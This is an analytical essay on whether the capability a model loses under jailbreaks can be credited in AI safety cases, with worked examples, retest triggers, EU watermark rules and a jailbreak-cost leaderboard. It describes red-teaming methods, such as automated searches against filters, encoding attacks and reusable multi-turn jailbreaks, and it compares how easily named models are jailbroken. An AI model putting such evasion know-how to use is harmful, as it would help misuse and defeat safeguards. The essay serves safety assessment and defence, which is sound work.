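Five data points are too few to support a forecast, even when they lie close to a line. For the five Claude models, with Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, a straight line fits the losses well when they are plotted against the average score without an attack, a rough measure of capability. The line reaches zero at a score of about 89%. A curve on which the loss shrinks by a constant proportion for each extra percentage point of score fits slightly better, and still gives a loss of about 5% at a score of 90%. The data don't show which is right, and the choice matters to a defender who needs a loss of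 4%.

The points depend on choices that could change, so more precise measurements would not solve this. The last point combines a new model with a new thinking setting. Opus 4.6's result at the standard setting would suggest that the improvement had almost stopped. The average also depends on the mixture of attacks, and a set with fewer codes would have shown smaller losses from the start. Above all, every model faced the same attacks, whereas real attackers abandon those that work badly. A defender can use the plot to check whether an old claim still holds, but has to measure each new model separately.

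### When a loss should last

One way to judge whether a loss will last is to ask what an attacker with perfect tools would still lose. A perfect tool for removing an invisible watermark would return the unmarked picture, so the attacker would lose nothing. A perfect edit to an open-weight model would remove the refusals and leave every skill intact. These losses may last for years if good tools are slow to appear, but the protection does not guarantee that they will.

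A loss should last if removing the protection necessarily destroys the content the attacker wants. An upload filter would meet this condition if it recognised every forbidden picture that people would recognise, however good the attacker's tools were. This is hard to achieve because the filter has to agree with people on every picture an attacker could make.

The loss should also last if the attack erases information that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. For example, removing a mark from a scanned document might blur a serial number beyond recovery. A better image generator could replace it with a convincing number, but could not determine the correct one. That matters to somebody who needs the real number, but not to a forger who only needs the document to look genuine. A mathematics problem with a missing condition differs from a coding problem with one in the same way. The defender also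 has to show that no gentler attack would have kept the information.

Built-in damage lasts only if every method of removal triggers it and the attacker has no undamaged copy to return to. Self-destructing models meet neither condition. A service that runs only on the developer's computers has an advantage because the attacker never holds a copy and the developer can close the attacker's account after a failed attempt.

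OpenAI proposes a condition of this kind for long tasks. It argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, performance would fall and the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. Whether the effort rises that fast depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a task takes 100 turns and each attempt at a turn succeeds 95% of the time. An attacker who can repeat a failed turn needs about 105 attempts on average. If one failure ends the whole task, only 0.6% of runs succeed, and the attacker needs about 170 runs on average. The defender therefore has to make failures hard to recover from, for instance by closing accounts, as well as making each turn need a new attack. GPT-5.6 did not meet this condition during testing, because the UK AI Security Institute found reusable jailbreaks that worked across long tasks.

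## Deciding how much weight the loss can carry in a safety case

A developer who has measured a degradation loss still has to decide how far to rely on it before releasing a model. Engineers set out such decisions in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. Several smaller claims support this and each needs its own evidence. One is that the people hired to attack the safeguards are more competent than the novices they stand in for.

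In a safety case that relies on this loss, the developer usually estimates how much the model would help an attacker with no safeguards, then reduces that estimate by the share of ability that a jailbreak destroys. If a jailbreak destroys 30% of the model's ability, the developer counts 70% of the help.

### Where the discount enters

In Clymer and colleagues' example, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The results show how much time an attacker needs to get a given number of answers. The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

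a × D × the average of p(t),

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who spends time t on it. The average covers attackers with different amounts of patience. Safeguards lower it by adding delay. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would reach a 5% chance of success after ten days, and getting past the safeguards takes another twenty. The same 5% now takes thirty days, and anyone who gives up earlier never reaches it.

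A jailbreak that damages the model's answers lowers their grades, so this calculation can already include the loss. If it does, a developer who also takes 30% off the final estimate counts the same damage twice. A separate discount makes sense only if the testers recorded whether the model answered but not how well.

Clymer and colleagues did not count on the loss in their worst case. They simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and works on any request, and assumed that the model would then behave as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, while the developer had promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. That argument holds whether or not jailbreaks damage the model, so it is safer than one that relies on the damage. But it works only for harms that take an attacker a long time. A month would be too slow if a jailbroken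 model could help someone do the harm in a few days.

### The decisions in order

A developer who does want to credit the loss should make six decisions, in this order.

1. Name the attacker and the harm. Clymer and colleagues chose novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.
2. Take the smallest loss found under tuned attacks, and pay testers to look for it. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters, testers earned their reward once they got half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They had little reason to look for a less damaging attack.
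3. Run the deterrence test and the sufficiency test. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 asks a similar pair of questions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covers both the absolute risk from a model and the risk the model adds when other models exist.
4. Set a margin, which is an amount to subtract from the measured loss for errors and for attacks that nobody has found yet.
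5. Set an expiry date.
6. List the events that force a retest before that date.

In this invented example, a company sells online access to a model, and the harm it wants to prevent is a novice completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. The attacker is one untrained person who will use any published jailbreak, so the company sets the cost C at zero. In a trial with a harmless version of the procedure, novices using the model without safeguards succeed 60 times in 100. Experts set the dangerous level at 50 successes in 100. Novices succeed 45 times in 100 with the best open model, whose refusals somebody has already removed. The company can't afford to repeat the trial for every jailbreak, so it measures the loss on related tasks with known answers and applies it to the 60 successes.

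The deterrence test requires a loss of at least 25%, and the sufficiency test a loss of more than 17%. The least damaging attack found causes a loss of 38%. The company subtracts four percentage points for sampling error. It subtracts another four because the last two weeks of searching lowered the smallest loss from 42% to 38%, and two more weeks might lower it by the same amount. That leaves 30%, so the model passes both tests. A year later, the company repeats the work for a successor model.

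| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success without safeguards (U) | 60 | 75 |
| Novices' success with the best open model (B) | 45 | 48 |
| Dangerous level (H) | 50 | 50 |
| Loss needed for deterrence | 25% | 36% |
| Loss needed for sufficiency | over 17% | over 33% |
| Smallest loss found | 38% | 20% |
| Discount after the margin | 30% | 12% |
| Success that survives a jailbreak | 42 | 66 |

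Even with the old discount, the successor would have failed, because 70% of 75 is 52.5, which is above both 48 and 50. The new measurement makes the failure much clearer. The company now has to leave the loss out of its case and show that the other safeguards are enough.

The approval of the first model also has a weak point, because the margin covers sampling error and undiscovered attacks but not the possibility that the loss is quite different in laboratory work than on test questions. If the least damaging jailbreak reduced novices' success by only 15%, they would succeed 51 times in 100, and the model would fail both tests. The company should repeat the trial with at least that jailbreak before relying on the discount.

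### Expiry dates and retests

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case remains valid and why. It adds that the case should state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the developer is working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the argument. A safety case that relies on the degradation loss has the same problem. Developers want their models to follow long and complicated instructions, and a model that does this well also loses less capability under a complicated jailbreak.

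The invented company might choose three months, counted from the date of the measurement rather than the release. A short period is sensible because the testers were still finding attacks that did less damage when they stopped. For comparison, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

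Some events should end the period early.

- A new model or a new setting can change both U and L, and the direction is hard to predict. When Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared two versions of Grok, the newer one resisted all the expert-designed biology jailbreaks that had worked reliably on the older one. It was at least as vulnerable in the four other subjects.
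- A new public attack can lower L overnight. In the invented case, a jailbreak that caused a loss of 15% would be enough to end the approval.
- A better open model raises B, but it can also lower L if the attacker uses it to check the jailbroken model's answers.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that keeping a safety case continuously up to date can overload a developer with evidence. Updating it only when one of a short list of triggers occurs takes less work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praised one developer for promising to update its safety cases after release but called for more detail on what would make an update necessary, which such a list would provide.

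An expiry date is of little use for an open-weight model because, as *Security Stress Test* points out, developers cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. The loss would have to last for as long as anyone might want to use the model, and few of the losses measured so far could support that claim.

### Whether the loss should count at all

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* recommends that safety cases for the most advanced models should not rely on the loss. It also recommends that risk assessments should not lower their estimate of the help a jailbroken model gives unless the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task has been tested. The second recommendation is less strict, and the invented company could meet it by running the extra trial.

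One argument for a discount is that a partial loss still hinders less skilled attackers. Zhu and colleagues' results partly support this. They tried their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests to models protected by Anthropic's filters. The strongest attack, which requires an automated search against the filters, got past them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. An attacker who could not run that search might have used a code based on number sequences, which got past the filters 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' ability by about a third. For that attacker, a 30% discount would have been about right, but only until someone published a prompt from the stronger attack, because using a finished prompt takes no skill.

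Small losses may also compound. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses a simple model to suggest that safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets with a process that has many steps by several orders of magnitude. The model assumes that the steps are independent, but a jailbreak that gets good answers at one step will often get them at the next.

Defenders may also argue that the loss adds to other layers of protection. If filters stop 99 attackers in 100 and a jailbreak destroys 30% of the model's value, the remaining risk is 0.7% of the original only if the attackers who get past the filters suffer the average loss. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the attack that was best at getting past the filters did very little damage to the model, so the loss added little protection against the attackers the filters were least likely to stop.

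The other layers of defence also need checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. A safety case that accepted a small loss because it assumed the filters would catch most attacks would have been wrong about those chats.

Anthropic gives the loss some weight, but not much. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it considers how jailbreaks damage a model's capabilities, but its main argument is that the safeguards make widely effective jailbreaks much harder to produce. In a later account of its filters, Anthropic reports that some attacks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to as little as 32%. It calls the variation between attacks concerning, because attackers could probably develop better ones.

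Anthropic's draft severity scale, which marks jailbreaks down for unreliable output, lets assessors raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough. Its example is a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. This is a sensible limit on any discount for unreliability, because unreliable answers hinder someone who needs weeks of guidance but offer little protection when one correct answer is enough.

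A safety case can therefore reasonably give the loss some weight when the attacker is unskilled, the harm takes many steps and the developer can withdraw access. That weight should be based on a recent test of the model in question, and the case should still hold against skilled attackers without counting the loss.

### What the EU Code asks of watermarks

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable way. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, or 2 December for systems already on the market. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

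Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires marks to withstand common processing as far as technically feasible. Its examples include compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning. Providers must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal and regeneration. For both kinds of test, they use the same measures as for unaltered content, such as the detector's error rate.

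None of the code's measures for providers takes damage to the content into account, so a provider gets no credit for that damage when its detector fails on a ruined picture. The code acknowledges that ordinary processing can cause "varying degrees of distortion", but doesn't say how much distortion an attack must cause before the loss of the mark stops mattering. Ignoring damage suits the code's purpose of helping people recognise AI-generated content, since a blurred fake can still deceive. But it makes error rates hard to compare, because a provider that tests only gentle attacks will report better results than one that tests harsh ones.

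Providers could add the missing measurement themselves, because the code lets them use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They could report the error rate for each attack alongside the share of attacked pictures that human raters still accept. The code also requires tests before launch and regularly afterwards, but it doesn't set an interval, so a provider that relies on damage to deter removal would have to decide how long its test results remain valid.

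### Measuring the attacker's money instead

To estimate the costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and combined them in 1,500 ways, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an expert. They tried the combinations on 72 requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in any one subject. The cost is an estimate for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools.

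| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

This method has practical advantages over measuring the loss. Outsiders can apply it to any model they can reach online, they don't need a version without safeguards, and the results are easy to compare. The differences are also large enough to remain clear despite considerable error. In a sample that people had checked, the automated graders missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks but rarely counted a failure as a success.

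The dollar figures are much less useful as absolute prices. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work especially well against strongly protected models. An attack of this kind was the strongest in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, and someone using one might pay more or less than $14,000. Even $14,000 is within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues gave their novice, although a novice would also need the tools and the time to use them.

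The leaderboard cannot replace a measurement of the loss either, because its graders checked whether answers were relevant, specific and detailed, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues defend this omission by saying that the loss disappears as models become more capable and "cannot be relied upon for safety". They are right not to rely on the loss, but "disappears" is too strong, given the 40% average loss in Zhu and colleagues' trial on long biology tasks.

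If someone publishes a working jailbreak and attacks suddenly take much less effort, the developer of a hosted model can make them harder again by blocking that jailbreak. If L shrinks because the model has become more capable, the developer has no similar fix, because customers are paying for that added capability.
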